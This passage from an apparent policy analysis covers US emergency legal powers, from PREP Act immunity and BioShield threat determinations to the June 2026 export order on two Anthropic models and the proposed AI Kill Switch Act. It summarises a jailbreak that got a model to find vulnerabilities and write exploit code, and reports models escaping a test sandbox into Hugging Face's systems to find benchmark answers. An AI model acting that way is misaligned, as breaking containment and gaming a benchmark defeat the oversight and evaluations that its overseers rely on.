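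As of July 2026, HHS planned to propose an injury table for COVID-19 countermeasures in November. HHS would presume that a product had caused a listed injury if symptoms began within a set time, so claimants would no longer have to prove the cause. The table must meet the same scientific standard as individual claims. Kennedy, who once called the COVID-19 vaccine "the deadliest vaccine ever made", would make the final decision on which injuries HHS lists.

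### Whether companies need immunity

The best evidence that companies need protection from lawsuits comes from 1976, when the government wanted to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who would not supply the vaccine without protection. Congress then made the federal government the defendant in place of the companies. The pandemic never came, but some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and thousands filed claims against the government.

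The threat of lawsuits can therefore delay a vaccine. Even a company that expects to win most lawsuits might decline to sell a cheap product to 200 million people if defending those lawsuits could cost more than the product earns. The delay would matter most in an outbreak, when a company must produce quickly and has little safety data.

In 1976, Congress protected vaccine makers without closing the courts to injured people. Under the PREP Act, HHS decides whether products it recommended hurt someone, and it can pay compensation only from money that Congress has provided. It is also unclear how much immunity sped up the COVID-19 vaccines, because the government had promised to buy large quantities before the trials finished. The case for protecting companies from ruinous lawsuits is strong, but it does not justify a one-year deadline for filing claims or the lack of any appeal to a court.

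### Immunity attached to an AI finding

The PREP Act protects those who supply a remedy from lawsuits over the remedy, but not from lawsuits over causing the disease. In an AI emergency, one company might both cause the harm and supply the remedy, for example if its model broke into hospital networks and its engineers then had to stop the attack. An AI statute would have to distinguish between causing the emergency and responding to it.

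A cloud-computing provider asked to cut off a dangerous AI system would have good reason to hesitate, because customers who relied on the system could sue for breach of contract and lost business, while the people protected by the shutdown would pay the provider nothing. If the provider were immune from lawsuits for following an official order, it could act within minutes instead of waiting for legal advice.

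Some cloud providers sell their own AI models, and total immunity might lead them to cut off a rival more widely or for longer than necessary. Congress could limit the immunity to what the order required and leave providers liable for gross negligence.

A bank or hospital that shares records of an attack might also fear lawsuits, either over its customers' privacy or because the records expose its own poor security. Congress could protect sharing without excusing the poor security. Patients could still sue a hospital for leaving its systems open to attack, but not for sending the evidence to investigators.

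Immunity for the developer whose model caused the danger would have the opposite effect. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test its model thoroughly and to delay a release when the results look bad. If an AI finding removed that liability, the developer would be better off with an emergency large enough to trigger the finding than with a smaller accident, and it might lobby officials to declare an emergency.

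Developers have one good argument for some protection. A company that expects an early warning to lead to ruinous lawsuits may stay silent until someone else discovers the danger. Congress could make a prompt report inadmissible against the developer, while letting injured people prove the same facts from other records. It could withdraw this protection from a developer that delayed its report or deleted records. Congress could also give developers immunity for harm caused by an emergency repair, such as an update that disabled a useful function, while keeping them liable for the original attack.

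The PREP Act gives immunity from claims for any loss "relating to" the use of a countermeasure. If Congress copied those words into a law for AI emergencies, a developer could argue that almost every loss in the emergency related to its repair. The law could instead list the protected acts and exclude any harm that began before those acts.

Responder immunity would still leave some injured people without a remedy, such as a patient harmed because a hospital lost the software that checked drug doses. Congress could let them claim against the government, as it did in 1976, and let the government recover the money from the developer if its model had made the shutdown necessary. The cost would fall on the company best able to prevent the next emergency, and the cloud provider could cut off the system without fear of having to pay for the resulting injuries.

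## Material threat determinations made before any attack

Companies protected from lawsuits still need buyers, and few people want an anthrax vaccine in an ordinary year. After the 2001 attacks, drug companies blamed the shortage of such products on the lack of a market. President Bush proposed a remedy in January 2003, and Congress enacted it in July 2004 as the Project BioShield Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that the law lets the government promise to buy a product that is still years from completion. Before HHS can make that promise, the DHS Secretary must ordinarily make a material threat determination about the agent the product would counter.

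### From threat to purchase

The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. DHS assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents, consulting HHS and other agencies. Its Secretary determines which of them present "a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security".
2. The HHS Secretary assesses what exposure to each of those agents would do to public health, and determines which ones call for countermeasures.
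3. HHS checks whether suitable countermeasures exist. If one does not, the two Secretaries may ask the President to approve a public call for it. The call promises to buy the first product that meets stated conditions, and estimates the quantity and price.
4. The HHS Secretary decides whether a particular product belongs in the national stockpile. The Secretary must consider how much is needed, whether a company could deliver it within 10 years, and whether it lacks a significant commercial market.
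5. HHS notifies four congressional committees and arranges the purchase.

HHS may buy the product before FDA approves it if the data "support a reasonable conclusion" that it will qualify for approval within 10 years. The contract must normally require the company to seek approval, and it may set a lower price for doses delivered before then. If an attack came before approval, doctors would probably use the product under an emergency use authorization, which the same material threat determination can support.

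A determination also let companies earn vouchers under a 2016 law. FDA gave a voucher to a company that won approval for certain new drugs against a listed agent. The voucher entitled its holder to a faster review of a different drug, with a target date four months earlier than usual, according to FDA's *Material Threat Medical Countermeasure Priority Review Vouchers* (2018). The U.S. Code's *Priority review to encourage treatments* barred new awards after 1 October 2023.

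All these consequences help someone develop or supply a remedy. A material threat determination does not itself restrict who may own, study or sell the agent.

### How DHS judges an agent

DHS first compares many agents in terrorism risk assessments. Its computer models simulate millions of attacks and combine the likelihood of each with the harm it would do. DHS then examines the highest-ranked agents one at a time, according to an archived government web page, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*.

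The second study is the material threat assessment. Intelligence officials help DHS describe a plausible attack by terrorists who want to cause as many casualties as possible. DHS models how the attackers would obtain and produce the agent, how well it would spread, how much they would release, and how the weather would affect it. From this, DHS estimates how many people would receive each level of dose.

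HHS uses that estimate to calculate how many people would fall ill, need hospital care or die, and how soon treatment would have to reach them. By June 2011 HHS had issued 19 reports on this modelling, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), a review of how the two departments work together.

The material threat assessment considers what a capable attacker could do with an agent, not how likely an attack is. HHS insisted in its reply to GAO that the assessments do not estimate likelihood, and objected to GAO calling them measures of "risk". Likelihood does affect which agents DHS chooses to examine.

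Both kinds of DHS assessment are classified, and the law requires DHS to use all relevant intelligence, however secret. HHS publishes the names of the agents in its countermeasure strategy. It must also publish its assessments of available countermeasures, but it can leave out anything that would reveal a weakness in the country's health defences. An outside scientist can therefore learn that DHS considers plague a material threat, but cannot check its estimate of how many people an attack would expose.

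### Agents with a determination

By June 2011, DHS had completed 17 material threat assessments and issued 14 determinations. A June 2014 list from the Congressional Research Service adds cyanide compounds and volatile nerve agents, which evaporate easily.

Neither list gives dates for the determinations, but HHS needed one before it could sign a Project BioShield contract. DHS must therefore have made its determination for an agent by the date of the first contract for a countermeasure against it. The table uses those contract dates where they exist. For other agents except Ebola, it gives the date of the first list that includes them.

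| Agent | Determination made by | Contracts, 2004–2013 | What HHS bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | November 2004 (drug-resistant strains by June 2011) | $1,454 million | Vaccine and two treatments |
| Radiological and nuclear agents | March 2005 for at least one of them | $235 million | Drugs for radiation sickness and contamination |
| Botulinum toxin | June 2006 | $476 million | Antitoxin |
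| Ebola virus | 2006 | None | |
| Smallpox | June 2007 | $1,085 million | Vaccine and an antiviral drug |
| Marburg and Junin viruses, plague, tularemia, typhus, glanders, melioidosis | June 2011 | None | |
| Volatile nerve agents | September 2013 | $58 million | A drug to stop seizures |
| Cyanide compounds | June 2014 | None | |

### What the money bought

Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance for the programme's first ten years, to show companies that the money was there. Later Congresses took back or redirected $2.291 billion of it. About $1.8 billion of that went to BARDA to help companies develop products, and most of the rest paid for basic research and pandemic influenza. HHS committed the remaining $3.3 billion, an average of $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million originally planned.

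HHS signed contracts for 12 products. By 2014 the FDA had approved two that were unapproved when HHS bought them, the botulinum antitoxin and the anthrax treatment raxibacumab. No smallpox attack came, but the FDA later approved the smallpox vaccine as Jynneos, and health workers used it against a natural outbreak of mpox in 2022. It is harder to evaluate the programme's main purpose, protection against attacks, and the Congressional Research Service noted that lawmakers might struggle to tell how much safer the programme had made the country.

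The programme's first contract was its worst failure. In November 2004 HHS hired VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, to deliver 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years. At about $878 million, the contract was the programme's largest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. VaxGen missed a milestone, and HHS cancelled the contract on 19 December 2006.

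The government lost little money because it had agreed to pay on delivery. VaxGen kept only about $2 million, which covered security improvements that HHS had required. But the new vaccine did not reach the stockpile, and HHS eventually spent $700 million on nearly 29 million doses of the existing one.

Paying only on delivery protects taxpayers if a product fails, but a small company with nothing else to sell may be unable to absorb the loss. On the day HHS cancelled the VaxGen contract, a new law created BARDA, which can fund advanced development before a product is ready for a purchase contract. HHS can also now pay up to half of a BioShield contract before delivery, as the company reaches agreed milestones.

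When the ten-year appropriation ended, Congress switched to annual funding, starting with $255 million for 2014. Some companies objected that a multiyear fund had made it easier to attract investors. DHS can determine that a threat exists, but a company also needs to believe that Congress will still be paying when the product is ready.

### Old determinations and new diseases

A determination has no expiry date. DHS must assess threats "on an ongoing basis", but the statute sets no schedule for reconsidering agents already on the list. Every agent on GAO's 2011 list was still listed in 2014. A House bill introduced that year would have required DHS to review its earlier determinations, but it did not become law.

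DHS updates some of the science behind its determinations. It began a smallpox assessment in 2010 at HHS's request, at least three years after the smallpox determination. GAO reported in October 2017 that laboratory research had changed DHS's risk data on eight biological agents since 2010. However, new data do not automatically reopen a determination. An outdated determination can be expensive, because HHS has to keep replacing vaccines and drugs as they expire. Removing an agent would make some products ineligible for BioShield money, so their makers have a reason to resist.

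The list also does not rank the agents. In BioShield's first decade, HHS spent about 90% of its purchasing money on anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin, and bought nothing against eight other threats. The Congressional Research Service did not treat this as proof of bad planning. An ordinary antibiotic might already work against one agent, while a drug for another might take too many years to develop or be too hard to distribute after an attack. A yes-or-no finding does not help HHS make those choices. DHS's terrorism risk assessments do rank agents, but they are not public.

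New diseases are a more serious gap. DHS can model an anthrax attack because scientists know how the bacterium spreads and what dose causes illness. They had no such data for the COVID-19 virus before it appeared, so DHS could not have assessed it in advance.

The law offers a partial way round this. A product with an EUA can qualify for BioShield purchase without a material threat determination, but by then someone has developed it. HHS's broader list of priority threats covers both natural outbreaks and attacks. ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) says that DHS and the intelligence agencies study deliberate threats for this list, while experts on human, animal and environmental health consider where a new pathogen might emerge.

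### What GAO found

GAO's main criticism in 2011 was that DHS had no written procedure for its material threat assessments. DHS had consulted other agencies in at least four ways across the 17 assessments. For most, it held a preliminary discussion with HHS, sometimes followed by one or two workshops. For one, it held neither. A DHS official said the department had sometimes skipped workshops to save on travel and contacted experts directly instead.

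HHS officials said that DHS had generally left them out of key decisions, although HHS relied on the results to decide what to buy and how much. In 2008 they had refused to sign a proposed agreement with DHS, partly for this reason. A poor choice of attack scenario could lead HHS to calculate deaths and doses from the wrong number of people exposed.

DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to set a timetable for written procedures. It defended the assessments as based on the best available science and judgment, but warned that some uncertainty was inevitable and that users needed to understand their limits. HHS also broadly agreed, but objected to any suggestion that it did not consult other agencies on its own modelling. GAO later reported that the two departments signed joint procedures in October and November 2012.

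A second review, GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), found that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk assessments since 2004, but that they had directly informed only two of the 12 response plans that GAO identified. An assessment that leads to a vaccine purchase should also inform a plan for distributing the vaccine.

### The programme in 2026

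The subsection that provides for determinations has no end date, but Congress has let related laws lapse. Core authorities under the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which covers much of the government's countermeasure work, expired in 2023, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). On 24 November 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill to renew them. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

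DHS's role in the process seems largely unchanged, since in August 2026 ASPR still described the department as working with intelligence agencies to identify deliberate threats. Funding is a larger problem. ASPR reported an estimate that the government needs $66.9 billion over five years to prepare properly for all its priority threats, and would fall $33.5 billion short if funding stayed at the 2026 level. ASPR has an interest in a larger budget, but the estimate suggests that officials have named far more threats than Congress has paid to address.

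### Judging an AI system by what it can do

A material threat determination concerns an agent itself, while most health findings concern a situation, such as an outbreak or a storm. Officials can make one when nobody is ill and no attack is under way, so it is the closest health precedent for finding an AI system dangerous before it has harmed anyone. The Commerce Department had no such procedure when it acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

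DHS's questions apply fairly well to AI. An official could ask whether an attacker could get access to a model or steal it, whether the model would supply a skill the attacker lacked, and how many people a realistic attack would hurt. Evaluators could test some of this directly, for instance by checking whether the model can break into a copy of a hospital's network. A finding could also release money for countermeasures, such as repairing hospital software before an attack.

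HHS's distinction between threat and risk would matter more for AI. If DHS overestimates the danger of a biological agent, the government may waste money on a vaccine, but shutting down an AI model because an official overestimated its danger would harm the maker and its customers. Evidence of what a model could do might justify buying defences, but an order to withdraw it should also require an estimate of how likely serious misuse is, given its safeguards and who can use it.

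The first big difference from health is that AI threats change faster. Anthrax is much the same hazard as it was in 2004, and in 2011 DHS planned to update its terrorism risk assessments only every four years. Developers replace AI models within months, and an existing model can become more capable if someone gives it better tools or trains it further. A permanent finding about one named model would not cover its successor, and might still restrict the old model after hospitals had fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Congress could instead define the dangerous ability, apply the finding to any model that demonstrates it, and let the finding lapse after a few months unless evaluators repeat the tests.

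The second difference is that an AI model is a commercial product in wide use. Some listed agents also have ordinary uses, such as botulinum toxin, which doctors inject in tiny doses, and cyanide, which gold mines use. DHS's determinations do not restrict those uses because they lead only to the purchase of remedies. A finding against an AI model could interrupt the work of millions of people, and the announcement might drive customers away before the government ordered anything.

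The developer would therefore need a chance to contest the evidence, which makes secrecy harder to justify than it is for anthrax. Publishing every test could show attackers how to misuse the model, but a company cannot answer a finding based on results it hasn't seen. The official could give the developer the results in confidence, withhold only what would reveal intelligence sources, and let independent experts with security clearances check the withheld material. If the developer fixed the problem, the evaluators could repeat the test before the official decided whether to keep the finding in force.

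## The June 2026 Commerce Department order on two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary system for checking the most capable AI models before release. Ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to restrict two such models made by Anthropic, which took both offline worldwide.

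### The voluntary system of 2 June

Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Like a material threat determination, this determination depends on what something could do, so officials can make it before anyone is harmed.

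The designation doesn't require a developer to do anything. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, and help officials choose those partners. Trump also specified that this part of the order did not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. But another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could still use export controls.

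### How the models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations, for finding and fixing software flaws.

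Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon notified Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models.

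The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company said the first call included no details of the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

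Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which can immediately require a single company to get an export licence, without public rulemaking. Commerce had regularly used such letters to block sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. But a ban covering every foreign national was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

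### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). More than 100 US companies and government agencies regained access, as did Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards, probably because officials could vet a list of institutions but not the general public.

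Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticizes the letter for setting no criteria for restoring the requirement and promising no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm represented a customer suing over the original order, but its description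 of the terms matches the passages it quotes.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and directs Commerce to control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the text reproduced by LegalFix, Commerce can use interim controls, such as telling a particular company that it needs a licence. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

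The power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the President to lead a regular process, including a period for public comment, in which several departments identify such technologies, according to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, what allowed the department to bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for public comment, but the statute ties even those controls to technology that officials have already identified. Commerce does not appear to have announced any such finding about these models.

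The other provision, export rule 744.22(b), lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would plausibly interest those users. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports this concern. But the rule covers specific countries, and Lutnick's letter barred every foreign person from using Fable 5, regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

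A broader objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce did not already have this power.

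The government has two possible answers. One is that remote users might use distillation to extract much of what export controls are meant to keep from them. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that a foreign national in the United States may receive a program's object code, the version a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, distillation probably doesn't make every conversation with a model an export either.

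The other answer is that some of a model's outputs, such as working attack code, may be controlled technology, which Rozenshtein considers arguable. This would support a licence requirement for those outputs, but Lutnick restricted all use of both models, including uses such as homework help. To justify the broader restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous requests from the rest.

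Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The order was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who could obtain the weights, because transferring weights is much closer to an ordinary technology export. The legal case for blocking ordinary customers is much weaker, and Commerce would face the same difficulty the CDC faced when it used an old quarantine law to ban evictions.

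No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it set aside. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### The department's security case

The government's argument starts from Anthropic's own account that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, so a method for removing them would give the public, including foreign spies, the same abilities. An administration official told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock those abilities fully. A White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to the entertainment site We Got This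 Covered. Neither the NSA's work nor Amazon's full report appears to be public.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. One official gave Axios a more practical reason for acting quickly, saying the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

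The administration said it had tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026)). A senior official called the controls a "last resort after begging them for hours" (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. If officials did set a 90-minute deadline, they left little time to judge whether the problem was serious, let alone fix it.

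At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. That answer is awkward because Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce may have relied on evidence from elsewhere, such as the NSA, but Kessler did not identify any.

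### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic first responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company described the jailbreak as narrow. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

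Anthropic later repeated Amazon's tests on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If a Chinese model could do everything in the report, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence would not have denied it those abilities.

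These results are persuasive evidence about the examples in the report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers may have stopped before finding the most harmful thing it allowed, and weaker models might have failed at a harder task. Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake and ran the comparison itself. An independent laboratory could have settled much of this by trying the same technique on harder targets, but nobody has published such a test.

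By 15 June, more than 80 cybersecurity specialists had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. One researcher told the Wall Street Journal that information about flaws of this kind helps defenders far more than attackers.

Anthropic wanted Congress to give the government a power to stop releases, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release new ones, since every current safeguard has some weakness. That warning seems right. A workable test would have to measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, and Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they exceed what other tools can do, how many kinds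 of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them.

### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration since early 2026, when it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and in August a judge ruled in its favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim", and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the judge found the measures "illegal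 and baseless".

The ruling gives critics a reason to doubt the administration's motives, although it did not concern the export letter. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that if advanced hacking ability was the problem, officials should have sent letters to other developers too.

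Other evidence suggests the order was not revenge. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had much to lose if Anthropic failed. Anthropic was also not the only company officials restrained. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners at the government's request. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks.

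The earlier conflict probably made officials less patient, but it probably wasn't the main reason they acted. One official told Axios that people who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed: "They screwed us" (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic countered that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. If Commerce had published criteria, outsiders could have checked whether it was treating Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

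### Comparison with section 319

The letter had weaker safeguards than a section 319 declaration in most respects, although its consequences for the company were far more severe.

| | Section 319 declaration | Commerce letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | None required, but HHS publishes the signed finding | Commerce did not publish the letter; Anthropic disclosed the order that night and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June |
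| Consultation | Public health officials, as the Secretary thinks necessary | No formal approval from other departments, according to Kessler |
| Expiry | 90 days unless renewed | None |
| Notice to Congress | Within 48 hours | Six days later, House members were still asking for the legal and factual basis |
| Court review | Possible, but challengers rarely have standing | Anthropic could show a clear injury, but the 2018 Act excludes ordinary review of agency decisions |

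Kessler told the House hearing that is-informed letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences. Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did take part in the calls with Amodei, but this kind of informal consultation leaves no record of who disagreed or what evidence they saw. Section 319 has nearly the same weakness.

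The letter gave about as much explanation as a section 319 document. It named the models and cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might use them, but it did not explain how the models created that risk, which Anthropic needed to know to determine what to fix.

The order had no expiry date, but the controls ended after 18 days, well short of the 90 allowed under section 319. The lack of an expiry date strengthened the government's position in the talks, because Anthropic was losing customers' trust every day while preparing to sell shares to the public, and only Lutnick could decide when the controls would end. The company might have agreed to fewer commitments if the order had been due to lapse after a week unless Commerce produced new evidence.

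Because of the exclusion in the 2018 Act, a challenger in court must generally argue that the Secretary exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. It is much harder to win by showing that the decision was poorly reasoned. Legion's lawyers took the first approach, and based on the arguments about remote access, they seem to have had a serious case.

### Where the letter was faster or stronger

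The government went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, and Anthropic complied within five hours of receiving the letter. The DEA, by contrast, took more than eight months to restrict three opioids under a procedure meant for imminent hazards. Lutnick did not have to wait for an attack or ask Congress for money. The threat of criminal penalties also let him stop a company from offering its product, which no section 319 declaration can do.

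That speed hurt defenders. Organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks, while officials wanted time to strengthen the government's systems. Anthropic already knew who these organizations were, so Lutnick could have exempted them in the original letter instead of waiting until 26 June.

The letter also covered less than its effect suggests. It restricted only foreign persons, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. It did not apply to the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results. An export power is poorly suited to a danger that does not depend on the user's nationality. Congress would have to create a different power to address domestic misuse or a model acting on its own, as sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act proposed in July.

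Commerce has kept the option of sending another such letter. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. A developer can still legally decline to show the government its model before release, but it must now consider whether Commerce would respond with a licence requirement.

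## The shutdown finding proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, about three weeks after Lutnick lifted the export controls, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the government order an AI system shut down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, gives two recent events as reasons for the bill. One was the June order, for which the two members said Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law". In the other, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful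 AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu's office published in a version dated 13 July, would let the DHS Secretary determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects computer networks, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. After such a determination, the company would have to obey an order to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The order could suspend certain accounts, cut off all users or shut the system down.

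### Which companies and models

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, pointed out in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies would reach that revenue figure. She also noted that the bill goes further than state AI safety laws by including companies that build products on someone else's model.

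The revenue test can wrongly exclude a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have applied to Anthropic's operation of Fable 5 in June 2026, however much the company earned from older models. DHS could argue that the $500 million refers to combined revenue from all of a company's large models, but a company facing a shutdown would dispute that.

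The computing test could weaken over time. The bill does not set a date for measuring cloud prices, so a model that cost $110 million to train might drop below the threshold as prices fall, even though it is no safer. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article against the bill, argues that revenue and computing power are poor proxies for how dangerous a rogue system is.

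CISA could fix both tests, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses and what the systems can do, among other factors. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the July text gives it no power to change the definition of an incident.

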